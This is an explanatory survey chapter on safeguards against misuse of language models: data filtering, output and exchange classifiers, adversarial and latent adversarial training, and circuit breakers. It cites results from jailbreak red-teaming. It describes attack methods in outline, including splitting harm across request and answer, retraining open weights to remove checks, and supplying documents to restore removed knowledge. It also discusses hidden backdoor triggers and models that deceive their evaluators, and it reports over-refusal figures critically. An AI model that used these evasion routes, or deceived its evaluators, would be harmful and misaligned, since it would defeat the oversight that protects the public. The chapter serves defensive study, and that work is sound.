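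Meta's Llama Guard judged the harmful requests in the table and also supplied the safety reward in reinforcement learning. That could have inflated the scores, but two other evaluators gave the reinforcement-trained models at least 97%. Llama Guard's influence on the definition of harm is harder to remove. The team kept a harmful training request only if Llama Guard judged its answer unsafe, so the training examples probably omit any hazards missing from Llama Guard's list. A draft may reveal such a hazard, but the model has learned no rule against it.

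The extra steps take some time. One Qwen model took 77 seconds on a set of mathematics problems instead of 58. On harmful requests it was faster than the original, because a refusal is short. A version trained to skip the draft for ordinary questions runs at about the original speed. Training on just 500 examples produced results close to those of the full set, so a small developer could afford the method.

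A blanket refusal is a poor response to someone who mentions self-harm. The team added 524 examples of supportive answers, and its AI judges preferred the trained models' responses over plain refusals in 88% to 95% of comparisons.

The drafts themselves can be dangerous. A company that runs its own model can hide them, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read its drafts and retrain it to skip the check.

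### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Training a model not to explain how to make a weapon doesn't remove what it knows, and further training can bring that knowledge out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred training steps or fewer, each a small update to the model's parameters, could consistently undo existing safeguards. The team instead removed the relevant documents before training began, so that the model would not learn information that a prompt could later extract.

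#### Filtering biology documents

The filtering worked in two stages. A language model made a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on subjects related to biological threats. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to exclude it. More than 90% of documents contained too few terms and went straight into the training data. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. For a stricter version, the team dropped the classifier and excluded every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% to 9% of the total.

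The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. It tested them on questions about dual-use biology, which stand in for dangerous knowledge but aren't especially dangerous themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, where chance is 25%, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

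On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss of general ability. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out, over ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. Harmless training on Wikipedia text quickly weakened circuit breakers, the method that acts on a model's internal activity, but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

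The team also trained models on false documents about biological threats. This added little protection and often raised the models' scores on the test questions, perhaps because the documents still made them more familiar with biology.

#### Facts are easier to remove than habits

Other researchers have filtered toxic and generally harmful text from training data with disappointing results, and their models sometimes resisted attacks less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can find and exclude. A tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model may need to have seen bad behavior to learn to avoid it. If this is right, removing data would work much better for keeping a model from learning a rare step in a weapon recipe than for preventing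 it from helping with harassment or fraud.

Filtering training data also relies completely on the definition of what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing benchmark as their target instead of writing a definition. If a developer finds a gap in the definition behind an input filter, it can retrain the filter in about a day. Fixing such a gap in a training data filter may mean training the whole model again, and if the weights are already public, the old version will remain in circulation.

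#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied this idea to Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. The company had reason to doubt that trained refusals would be enough. According to TechInformed, government evaluators found that the safeguards on the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Moonshot noticed that its models got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with both, using a test that requires a model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. The scores for two other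 open-weight models come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3. The removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model fails about twice as often as the version without the removal, but it still solves four out of five tasks.

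The cut succeeded by Moonshot's own standard. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On these figures, K3.1 Pro went from above DeepSeek's model to below it, so an attacker who could already download DeepSeek's model gained little. Measuring uplift against existing tools relies on the same reasoning and has the same drawback, since each developer's limit comes to depend on other developers.

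Several differences could explain why the removal had so much less effect than it did in *Deep Ignorance*.

- Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so anything K3 had already learned about security presumably remained. O'Brien's team started from nothing.
- Exploiting a flaw is closer to a skill than to a fact. A programmer who can understand unfamiliar code and work out why it crashes already has much of what an attacker needs, and Moonshot wanted to keep that ability.
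- The test gave the model the program's source code and a hint. The biology tests gave no supporting material, so a model had to know the answer.

No experiment has separated these explanations. If the main cause is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming, a stricter filter would reduce the hacking score further only by making the model worse at coding.

### What removal costs defenders

Data removal weakens the model for every user, the hospital's IT worker as well as the ransomware gang. Anthropic could lift some of its classifiers for a small group of defenders, but no company can lift a safeguard that consists of missing knowledge.

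Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security because more organizations can use them to inspect their own software, including old systems that hardly anyone reviews. Removing security data also makes the model worse at this, since a defender has to find a flaw before fixing it. The loss probably hurts organizations that can't get vetted access to a stronger closed model the most, and Moonshot's argument is about those organizations.

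In biology, the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* excluded every document containing two listed terms, regardless of context. Many of those documents must have been harmless, because the classifier approved them. A vaccine researcher might notice a difference in the model that a general test does not detect.

### How the knowledge can return

The simplest way to restore missing knowledge is to give the model a document that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the summary of a particular paper. Given the summaries, the filtered models did well. An agent with a search tool could find such documents by itself. The team points out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model much. That is reassuring when the paper contains the whole answer, but less so when the hard part is understanding the paper or combining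 it with others.

Circuit breakers made models worse at using documents supplied by an attacker, so they cover some of what filtering misses. No combination of defenses in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it such documents.

Further training can also restore the knowledge if the attacker has enough good material. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run 100 can probably run thousands more. They expect getting the material to be the main obstacle. The research dataset they used, together with its test questions and related datasets, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous documents may be harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much material an attacker would need. The obstacle is probably lower for hacking, because so much security material is public.

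A more capable model might also work out missing facts from the general science it still knows. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too small to test this.

A company that runs its own model can make use of the fact that documents restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest removing dual-use material from training and keeping it in a separate database that the model can consult only when serving a trusted user. A vetted vaccine researcher would then get detailed answers. If a stranger used a new jailbreak, the model still would not have learned the material.

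## Checking answers as they are written

If a model still has dangerous knowledge and a request gets past its training, the developer can check the answer before the user reads it. A useful answer usually reveals a harm that the request disguised, so an outcome model seems naturally suited to checking outputs. Researchers first tried output checks on something much less dangerous than weapons.

### A filter for injuries in stories

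In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, chose a single outcome to forbid. When a language model added a sentence to a story, that sentence was not allowed to injure any of the characters. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the probability that the new sentence added an injury, given the three sentences before it. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the sentence and generated another.

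Contractors labeled about 166,000 examples, mostly from fan fiction, to train the first version of the classifier. The team then made it more robust through adversarial training, which means finding examples that a model gets wrong and training it on them. First, contractors wrote sentences that described someone being injured but that the classifier accepted. Next, a language model paraphrased those sentences. Finally, contractors wrote more with a software tool that suggested changes. The three rounds produced about 19,000 training examples.

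| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The miss rate is low partly because the filter was strict. It rejected any sentence it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury, so it also rejected a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because a story can continue in many ways and the system could always try another sentence. When people compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. But someone who asks a chatbot how a nerve agent affects the body wants that particular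 information, and a chatbot that withheld a quarter of its harmless answers would lose its users.

Adversarial training doubled the time it took to find a failure but did not measurably reduce the misses in ordinary stories. There were only two misses, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, and the test could have failed to detect a real increase or decrease.

Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, called the results "a little bit disappointing" in Daniel Filan's podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The team had hoped for a much lower failure rate, and Ziegler thought other kinds of attack would probably still work. The team later decided its first announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes of searching, one member had found a plainly gruesome sentence that the final classifier accepted.

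The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the contractors' attack style instead of the injuries. If so, adversarial training had partly turned an outcome model into an adversary model, even though the definition of the forbidden outcome never changed. Many of the contractors' examples were also borderline. In one, a dead character looks around the afterlife and finds her father there, which implies that he has died too. More training can't settle whether that sentence adds an injury, because the answer depends on how injury is defined.

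In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that no defense they tested could fully stop chatbots from helping someone make a bomb. A classifier that read the request and the answer together did better than the other defenses in most respects.

### Making training examples from written rules

Redwood depended on people to label its examples, while Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, learn from examples that language models write. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with two lists in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, one list contains restricted activities, such as purifying the most tightly controlled chemicals or producing them in bulk, and the other contains permitted ones, such as explaining how soap or fireworks work.

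A model without safety training writes requests that cover both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. The developers then make more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks. They add ordinary harmless conversations and train two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. When the rules change, they can generate new examples without hiring people to label them.

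The list of permitted subjects reduces false positives and also helps the classifiers catch jailbreaks. They became much worse at this when the team left out the examples based on the list, probably because developers set the blocking threshold by how many harmless requests they are willing to refuse. If a classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry, they have to make it more lenient about both.

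The system also models the adversary. Its classifier is instructed to flag any attempt to communicate in code, regardless of content, and anything it can't understand at all. It would therefore flag two children inventing a secret alphabet with a chatbot.

#### Deciding before the answer is finished

Chatbots show an answer as they write it, so an output classifier that waited for the end would be too late. After each token *t*, Anthropic's classifier estimates the probability *p*ₜ that the complete answer will be harmful. If *p*ₜ exceeds a threshold, the system cuts off the answer.

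Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the scores would be 0.02, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.15. The answer stops at the third token, and the low fourth score makes no difference because the system never gets that far. What decides the fate of an answer is therefore its highest score so far:

*m*ₜ = max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ)

The developers want to train the classifier on *m*ₜ, since that matches how they will use it. But then only the token with the highest score gets corrected, which can make training unstable. They start with *p*ₜ and switch gradually, training on

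(1 − ω)*p*ₜ + ω*m*ₜ

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

A classifier can correctly flag a harmful answer but do so too late. Sharma and colleagues cut off the answers to 10,000 jailbreak attempts where the classifier would have stopped them, and found that 117 already contained harmful information. A bug in a prototype also let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and for a while one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak.

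### Results of the first version

Anthropic reported on two systems whose results are easy to confuse. To test the prototype, it invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too often to be sold as a product.

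The improved version was practical, but its main test was automated. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the model's trained refusals alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers increased the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

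People did better against a public demonstration in February 2025. It held out for five days against 339 participants, who together spent about 3,700 hours on it. By the end of the week, four of them had obtained detailed answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Their task was easier than a real attacker's because an automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. It was also easier because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them after the first successes.

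The 0.38-point rise was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. It is also an average, so it doesn't show who gets refused.

| Harmless material | Stopped by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.38% more than before |
| Chatbot users' chemistry questions | 3.4% more than before |
| Chemistry questions from a general knowledge exam | 1.5% |
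| PhD-level chemistry questions | 26% |

A working chemist would have found this system nearly unusable for difficult questions, but most other people would never have noticed it. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues therefore attribute the mistakes more to the classifier's weakness in chemistry than to the approach itself.

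#### The value of blocking part of an answer

Why count a jailbreak as a failure when it extracts half the information? Sharma and colleagues answer with a simple model of a project that has many steps. They assume that a beginner completes a step 95% of the time with full instructions and 50% of the time with half the detail. Their best tester got full detail on six questions out of ten. If that person got half the detail on the rest, the chance of completing any one step would be

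0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The chance of finishing a ten-step project falls from about 60% (0.95¹⁰) to 7% (0.77¹⁰). For a fifty-step project, it falls from nearly 8% to about 2 in a million.

The team presents this as an illustration, not an estimate. Its obvious weakness is that it assumes the steps are independent, when a person whose experiment fails can go back and ask what went wrong. The result also depends on having many equally hard steps. If a project has one hard step and the attacker can manage the others alone, the same safeguard lowers the chance of success only from 95% to 77%.

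### Answers that look harmless without the request

"Two spoonfuls will be enough" is harmless as a reply to a question about sugar in tea, but not to one about poison. The output classifier in the first version was given only the reply.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers learned to exploit this separation, so that neither the request nor the answer revealed the harm by itself. This is a more serious problem than an inaccurate classifier, because even a classifier that correctly applies a complete definition of harm to every word of the answer may miss the harm. What users can do with an answer depends partly on what they already know, including the question. Glukhov and colleagues had proved an extreme version of this point for censors that see only the answer.

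Anthropic's solution was the exchange classifier, which checks the request first, then keeps checking the answer alongside the request as the model writes it. The company found that its existing input classifier could do this without special training, so it used that classifier for the whole exchange and dropped the separate output classifier. Checking every answer with this larger model made the safeguard about 50% more expensive to run.

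### How much the exchange classifier helped

To compare the designs, Anthropic again paid people to attack them. It counted a vulnerability as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers sent far more queries to some systems than to others, so Cunningham and colleagues compare vulnerabilities per query. The intervals below are additional calculations from their counts.

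| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals are based on the assumption that each query is an independent trial with the same small chance of revealing a vulnerability. The lower limit is the rate at which testers would have a 2.5% chance of finding at least as many vulnerabilities as they did, and the upper limit is the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of finding no more than they did. If testers found two vulnerabilities, the limits are 0.24 and 7.22 divided by the number of queries.

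The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the old system's, but its interval contains the old system's entire interval. If the two systems were equally weak, the exchange classifier would account for 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities on average, because it received about a quarter of the queries. It would account for two or fewer about 25% of the time by chance. Based on these counts, the exchange classifier could be anything from about 19 times better than the old system to twice as bad.

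The three newer systems all judge the answer in the context of the request, so combining them gives a clearer result. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old system, a count that low would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the newer designs are better, but we can infer little from it about how much each change contributed.

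There are other reasons to be cautious about this comparison. The old system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. One skilled tester may send thousands of variations on a single idea, so the queries are not independent and the intervals understate the true uncertainty. Testers of the later systems were offered larger rewards and could study sample questions with scoring guides, so each query may have been a harder test, which probably makes the later systems look worse by comparison.

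The exchange classifier also appears to take more effort to break than the old system, though this comparison rests on even fewer cases. Four attacks got the old system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack did the same against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Nobody in the paid program found such an attack on the cascade, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A company's report that testers found no universal jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the testers were.

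### A cheap check before an expensive one

Anthropic used a two-stage cascade to reduce the cost. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the decision. If the small classifier flags a harmless exchange, the company pays for a second check, but the user notices nothing. The developers can therefore make the small classifier very sensitive.

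If the first check costs *c*₁, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *f* of exchanges, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

Anthropic's small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Together they used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounted for 77% of that. Combined with more efficient models and software, the cascade reduced the safeguard's compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

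The large classifier can't catch harmful exchanges that the small one lets through. If the small classifier flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the large one recognizes 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. Anthropic set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier testing. That is sensible, but it means even this threshold depends on known attacks.

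The first stage of the final version is a probe that reads the main model's internal activity. Anthropic estimates that this version uses roughly 1% extra compute.

The company also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this comparison overstates the new architecture's effect. Cunningham and colleagues built their own copy of the older design, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final version refuses about a third less than that copy, but slightly more than the exchange classifier alone (0.038%) or the cascade (0.036%). Most of the apparent drop from 0.38% must come from something other than the new architecture, such as different training, rules or ways of measuring.

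### What a flag means when harm is rare

Even if a classifier flags only 0.05% of exchanges, nearly all of its flags can be mistakes. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 90 of those. At that rate, it flags 5,000 exchanges a day, and 4,910 of them are harmless.

| | Flag rate of 0.05% | Flag rate of 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges flagged per day | 5,000 | 38,000 |
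| Harmful exchanges flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 4,910 | 37,910 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.8% | 0.24% |

The classifier catches 90% of the harmful exchanges in both columns, but only about one flag in 56 is correct at the lower rate and one in 422 at the higher rate. Harmful exchanges are too rare in this example for most flags to be correct. Even if the classifier caught all 100 of them without raising its flag rate, the share of correct flags at the lower rate would rise only from 1.8% to 2%.

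Whether 1.8% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. At the lower rate, the system interrupts about 55 harmless exchanges for every harmful one it stops. That is easy to justify if the harmful answer would have helped someone make a nerve agent and the harmless user only gets a refusal or a weaker model. It would be indefensible if the company closed the account or called the police after every flag. Having people review the flags first would be expensive. At two minutes each, 5,000 flags a day would take 167 hours to review, and 38,000 would take 1,267.

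A company could wait until an account has several flags before acting, but this would still catch chemists as well as criminals, because false flags are not spread randomly across users. Someone who asked the first version 100 harmless chemistry questions, with 3.4% of them blocked, could expect three or four flags. If false flags were random and occurred at the 0.05% rate, someone with 100 harmless exchanges would have about a 5% chance of at least one flag and only about a 0.1% chance of two or more.

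Developers sometimes accept a much higher rate. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with its wide safety margin, SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of sessions never switched to the weaker model, so up to 5% did. This figure is not directly comparable with 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges and these classifiers cover more subjects. It still shows that most of a system's false positives can come from the developer's choice of margin rather than the classifier's design.

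### New attacks and missing harms

Output checks have an advantage against novel attacks. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training examples, and the output classifiers did better on these than on familiar techniques. The team suggests that rewording a request in a new way may not make the answer look new, and that some of the unfamiliar jailbreaks damaged the model's answers in ways that made them look suspicious. Input filters lack this protection, which is consistent with the poor results some of them had when researchers changed only the form of a request.

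The advantage disappears when the attack changes the answer as well, because the classifier then has to recognize harmful content in a form unlike its training examples. Exchange classifiers probably reduce this problem, but attackers who knew they were facing them still got past. Similarly, more than 1,000 hours of paid outside testing before Fable 5's launch produced no universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek, but Amazon's researchers found a narrower way past its safeguards within days. The evidence suggests that an output check makes adaptive attacks succeed more slowly, less often and less completely.

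Reading the answer doesn't help against a specification gap, and the gap can even become part of the training. Under the first version's chemical weapons rules, the examples that teach the classifier what to allow include ransomware, counterfeit money and homemade guns, all labeled harmless. Anthropic included these examples on purpose, because the classifier had only one task and removing them made it less accurate. But they also trained it to let those harms through.

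The rules can also have gaps within the subject they are meant to cover. The published rules on making and using chemical weapons apply to chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most restrictive list. Chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War, is not on any of the treaty's lists because industry needs so much of it. A classifier might still flag a question about chlorine as a weapon because its general instructions mention widespread harm from chemicals, but it would not have learned to do so from the detailed rules.

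Anthropic's classifiers performed worse when built from a chatbot that already had safety training than when built from a model without it. The team thinks the chatbot brought its own idea of harm, for example by treating any discussion of explosives as dangerous, and that this interfered with the narrower definition. A broader sense of harm might well have filled some of the gaps in the rules, but it would also have led to more refusals of harmless questions, which the developers wrote the detailed rules to avoid.

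## Acting on the model's internal representations

A text classifier can miss a harm because the wording is unfamiliar, but the protected model has to interpret that wording before it can answer. The model processes text in successive stages called layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, often thousands, for every token. These lists are the model's representations. If some pattern in them accompanies weapon instructions regardless of wording, a developer can monitor for the pattern or retrain the model so that the pattern no longer leads to an answer.

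Some of the early interest in this idea came from researchers who worried that a model might pass every test and then do something terrible in ordinary use, without anyone attacking it.

### Inputs that nobody can construct

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wanted a way to train a model so that it never behaves "unacceptably", and Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) develops his proposal. Acceptability has to meet two conditions. A model that always behaves acceptably and also does well on average must be good enough to satisfy its developers, and requiring acceptable behavior must not make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes are therefore acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. Acceptability is an outcome model that covers only the worst results. Hubinger leaves its exact content open but gives honesty toward the developers as one candidate.

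The obvious method is adversarial training, which Redwood used on its injury classifier, but some inputs are impossible to find in advance. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a huge number from a public factoring contest. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but a tester would have to discover them first. Hubinger gives another example in which the trigger is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 2019, nobody could show that such a proof was possible.

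Christiano's solution was to make the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input instead of producing one. Such a description, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", is called a pseudo-input. Christiano wanted pseudo-inputs that a good model could realistically pass, and an adversary that could easily find one that a bad model would fail. A good model couldn't pass "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", because the description includes the failure.

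Hubinger turns this into a penalty that the model receives in training. If *M* is the model, *α* the pseudo-input and *x* an input that the model meets in use, then

penalty = P(*x* fits *α*) × P(*M* behaves unacceptably on *x*, given that *x* fits *α*)

If an evaluator thinks that one input in 1,000 will fit the description and that the model has a 50% chance of misbehaving on such an input, the penalty is 0.0005. The formula also handles the loaded description above. For that description, the second probability is 1, but the first is just the chance of meeting such an input, which is tiny for a good model, so the penalty is tiny too. Hubinger therefore has less need to restrict what the adversary may propose.

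The second probability is the hard one to estimate because nobody can run the model on an input that doesn't exist. The evaluator has to infer what the model would do from its internal workings. This evaluator is a stronger version of the model itself, such as a person who can consult it. It starts out uncertain and lowers its estimate only if the model is transparent enough that a problem would have been visible. Hubinger suggests three ways to make the model transparent: inspecting it after training, rewarding it during training for being easy to inspect, and designing it with separate parts for its knowledge and its goals. If none of these works, Hubinger thinks the scheme has little chance of succeeding.

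Training on such a penalty is also risky because a model might learn to look acceptable to the evaluator without being acceptable. One answer is that the penalty only has to work until the model can deceive, since a model that never gains that ability has no reason to fool anyone. This makes the timing of the checks very important.

### Disturbing representations instead of searching for prompts

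Latent adversarial training is a simpler method with a similar aim. A trigger can change a model's behavior only by first changing its representations, so the adversary can change those directly without finding the trigger. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) credits posts by Christiano and Hubinger for the idea.

They divide the model into a first part *f*, which turns an input *x* into a representation, and a second part *g*, which turns the representation into a response. Training then solves

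min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of Loss(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ is the model's parameters, *y* is the correct response, and δ is a disturbance no larger than ε. The inner step finds the disturbance that makes the response worst, and the outer step adjusts the model to respond correctly despite it. In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary disturbs *x* itself.

Some disturbed representations correspond to no possible input, so part of the training may go into preventing failures that could never happen. Hubinger's first probability was meant to avoid this by giving little weight to unlikely situations. Latent adversarial training uses only ε instead, and Casper and colleagues concede that they know of no principled way to choose ε.

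#### Failures that were absent from training

To test the method, the team planted eight trojans, hidden triggers that produce a set wrong response, in each model. They then trained the models further on clean data that did not include the triggers, and measured how well this removed the trojans and how well the models handled kinds of attack they had not encountered. The percentages below show how much more the balance between ordinary performance and robustness improved with latent training than with standard adversarial training.

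| Task | New attacks or unwanted text | Trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 68% more | 68% more for small patches, 1.5% more for natural features |
| Finding injuries in Redwood's stories | 1.1% more | 1.0% more |
| Writing text, first data set | About equal | Better |
| Writing text, second data set | Better | Worse |

The image results are strong, but the results for Redwood's stories are barely positive. The last two rows are the most puzzling. They use the same eight trojans and differ only in the surrounding text, yet a different method did better in each.

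With some settings, each method of training on clean text, including one that added random disturbances, made a trojan in the text-writing model harder to remove. Casper and colleagues could see this because they had planted the triggers. A developer who didn't know the trigger would see only that the model still behaved well on ordinary text.

The team also chose which layer to disturb by comparing results, including robustness, and the method is sensitive to that choice. Developers can't tune the layer this way for a failure they haven't foreseen. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, and the tests did not include jailbreaks, so the results are early evidence that the approach can work but offer little guidance on how to use it.

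### How circuit breakers work

Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers to defend against jailbreaks. They reason that an attacker can ask for a bomb recipe in countless ways, but the model must represent the recipe to write it. Developers would then have to cover only the harmful answers, rather than every way of asking for them.

#### Two sets of examples

The first set, the circuit breaker set, contains harmful answers. The team removed many of the accompanying requests because, in a model that has learned to refuse, a harmful request would mostly produce the representations of a refusal. Reading a harmful answer without the request puts the model in roughly the same state as writing one.

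The second set, the retain set, contains text that the model should handle as before. It includes everyday conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, the team also included refusals, because without them the training made the model less capable.

#### Two losses with changing weights

The developers keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy through a small number of added parameters. For the same text, let *r* be the frozen copy's representation and *r*′ the trained copy's. The two losses are

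rerouting loss = max(0, cos(*r*, *r*′))

retain loss = ‖*r* − *r*′‖

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers align in direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if *r* is (3, 4) and *r*′ is (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96, so the loss is high. If *r*′ becomes (4, −3), the cosine and the loss are both 0. The maximum stops training from pushing the representation past a right angle. The retain loss is the distance between the two representations, so it is 0 only when the trained copy represents ordinary text exactly as the original does.

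At step *t* of *T*, the total loss is

α(1 − *t*/2*T*) × rerouting loss + α(*t*/2*T*) × retain loss

where α is a constant. At the start all the weight is on rerouting. Halfway through, the split is three-quarters to one-quarter, and at the end the two are equal. Training therefore concentrates on breaking the harmful patterns first, then pays more and more attention to keeping everything else intact.

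#### What happens during an answer

If the trained model starts to produce a harmful answer, its layers generate representations unrelated to the ones that would have continued it, and the text turns into nonsense or a refusal. This happens without a separate monitor or threshold. Zou and colleagues measured the change in representations while Llama 3 processed the opening of a harmful answer. From layer 10, the first of the two layers they had trained on, the representations moved sharply away from the original model's, before the model had written a word of its own. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a detector for this change, so that the user would get an explanation instead of nonsense.

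### Results on attacks that were not in training

Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with a version of Mistral, another open-weight model, whose safety training had targeted one particular attack. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model fulfilled under nine kinds of attack and with no attack.

| | Mistral, original | Mistral, trained on one attack | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
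|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| The one attack used in training | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Worst result | 95.0% | 68.7% | 23.3% | 91.2% | 9.6% |
| Conversation score out of 10 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

The second column shows the usual weakness of an adversary model. The model in that column beat circuit breakers on the attack it had trained on but did worse on eight of the other nine tests, sometimes by more than 50 points. It also lost much more of its general ability than the model with circuit breakers did. Circuit breakers carried over to attacks that were not in their training data, although the team chose the settings using some attacks from a separate validation set.

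Circuit breakers also made AI agents harder to misuse. On 100 requests for harmful actions, such as fraud or harassment carried out through software tools, they cut the rate of compliance by more than 80%, even when the system forced the model to begin the action.

#### Later evaluations

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reports a 100% success rate for a type of attack that had succeeded 15.7% and 9.6% of the time in the original evaluation. This type of attack requires direct access to the model, so the result matters most for open-weight models, which give all users that access.

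The other objection is that the method makes models refuse more harmless requests. In Zou's test on ordinary chatbot conversations, Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Outside researchers tested the method on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and found that refusals rose from 4% to 38.5%. In one of their examples, the model refused to help someone with Covid who could hardly breathe and wanted to get treatment "without breaking the law".

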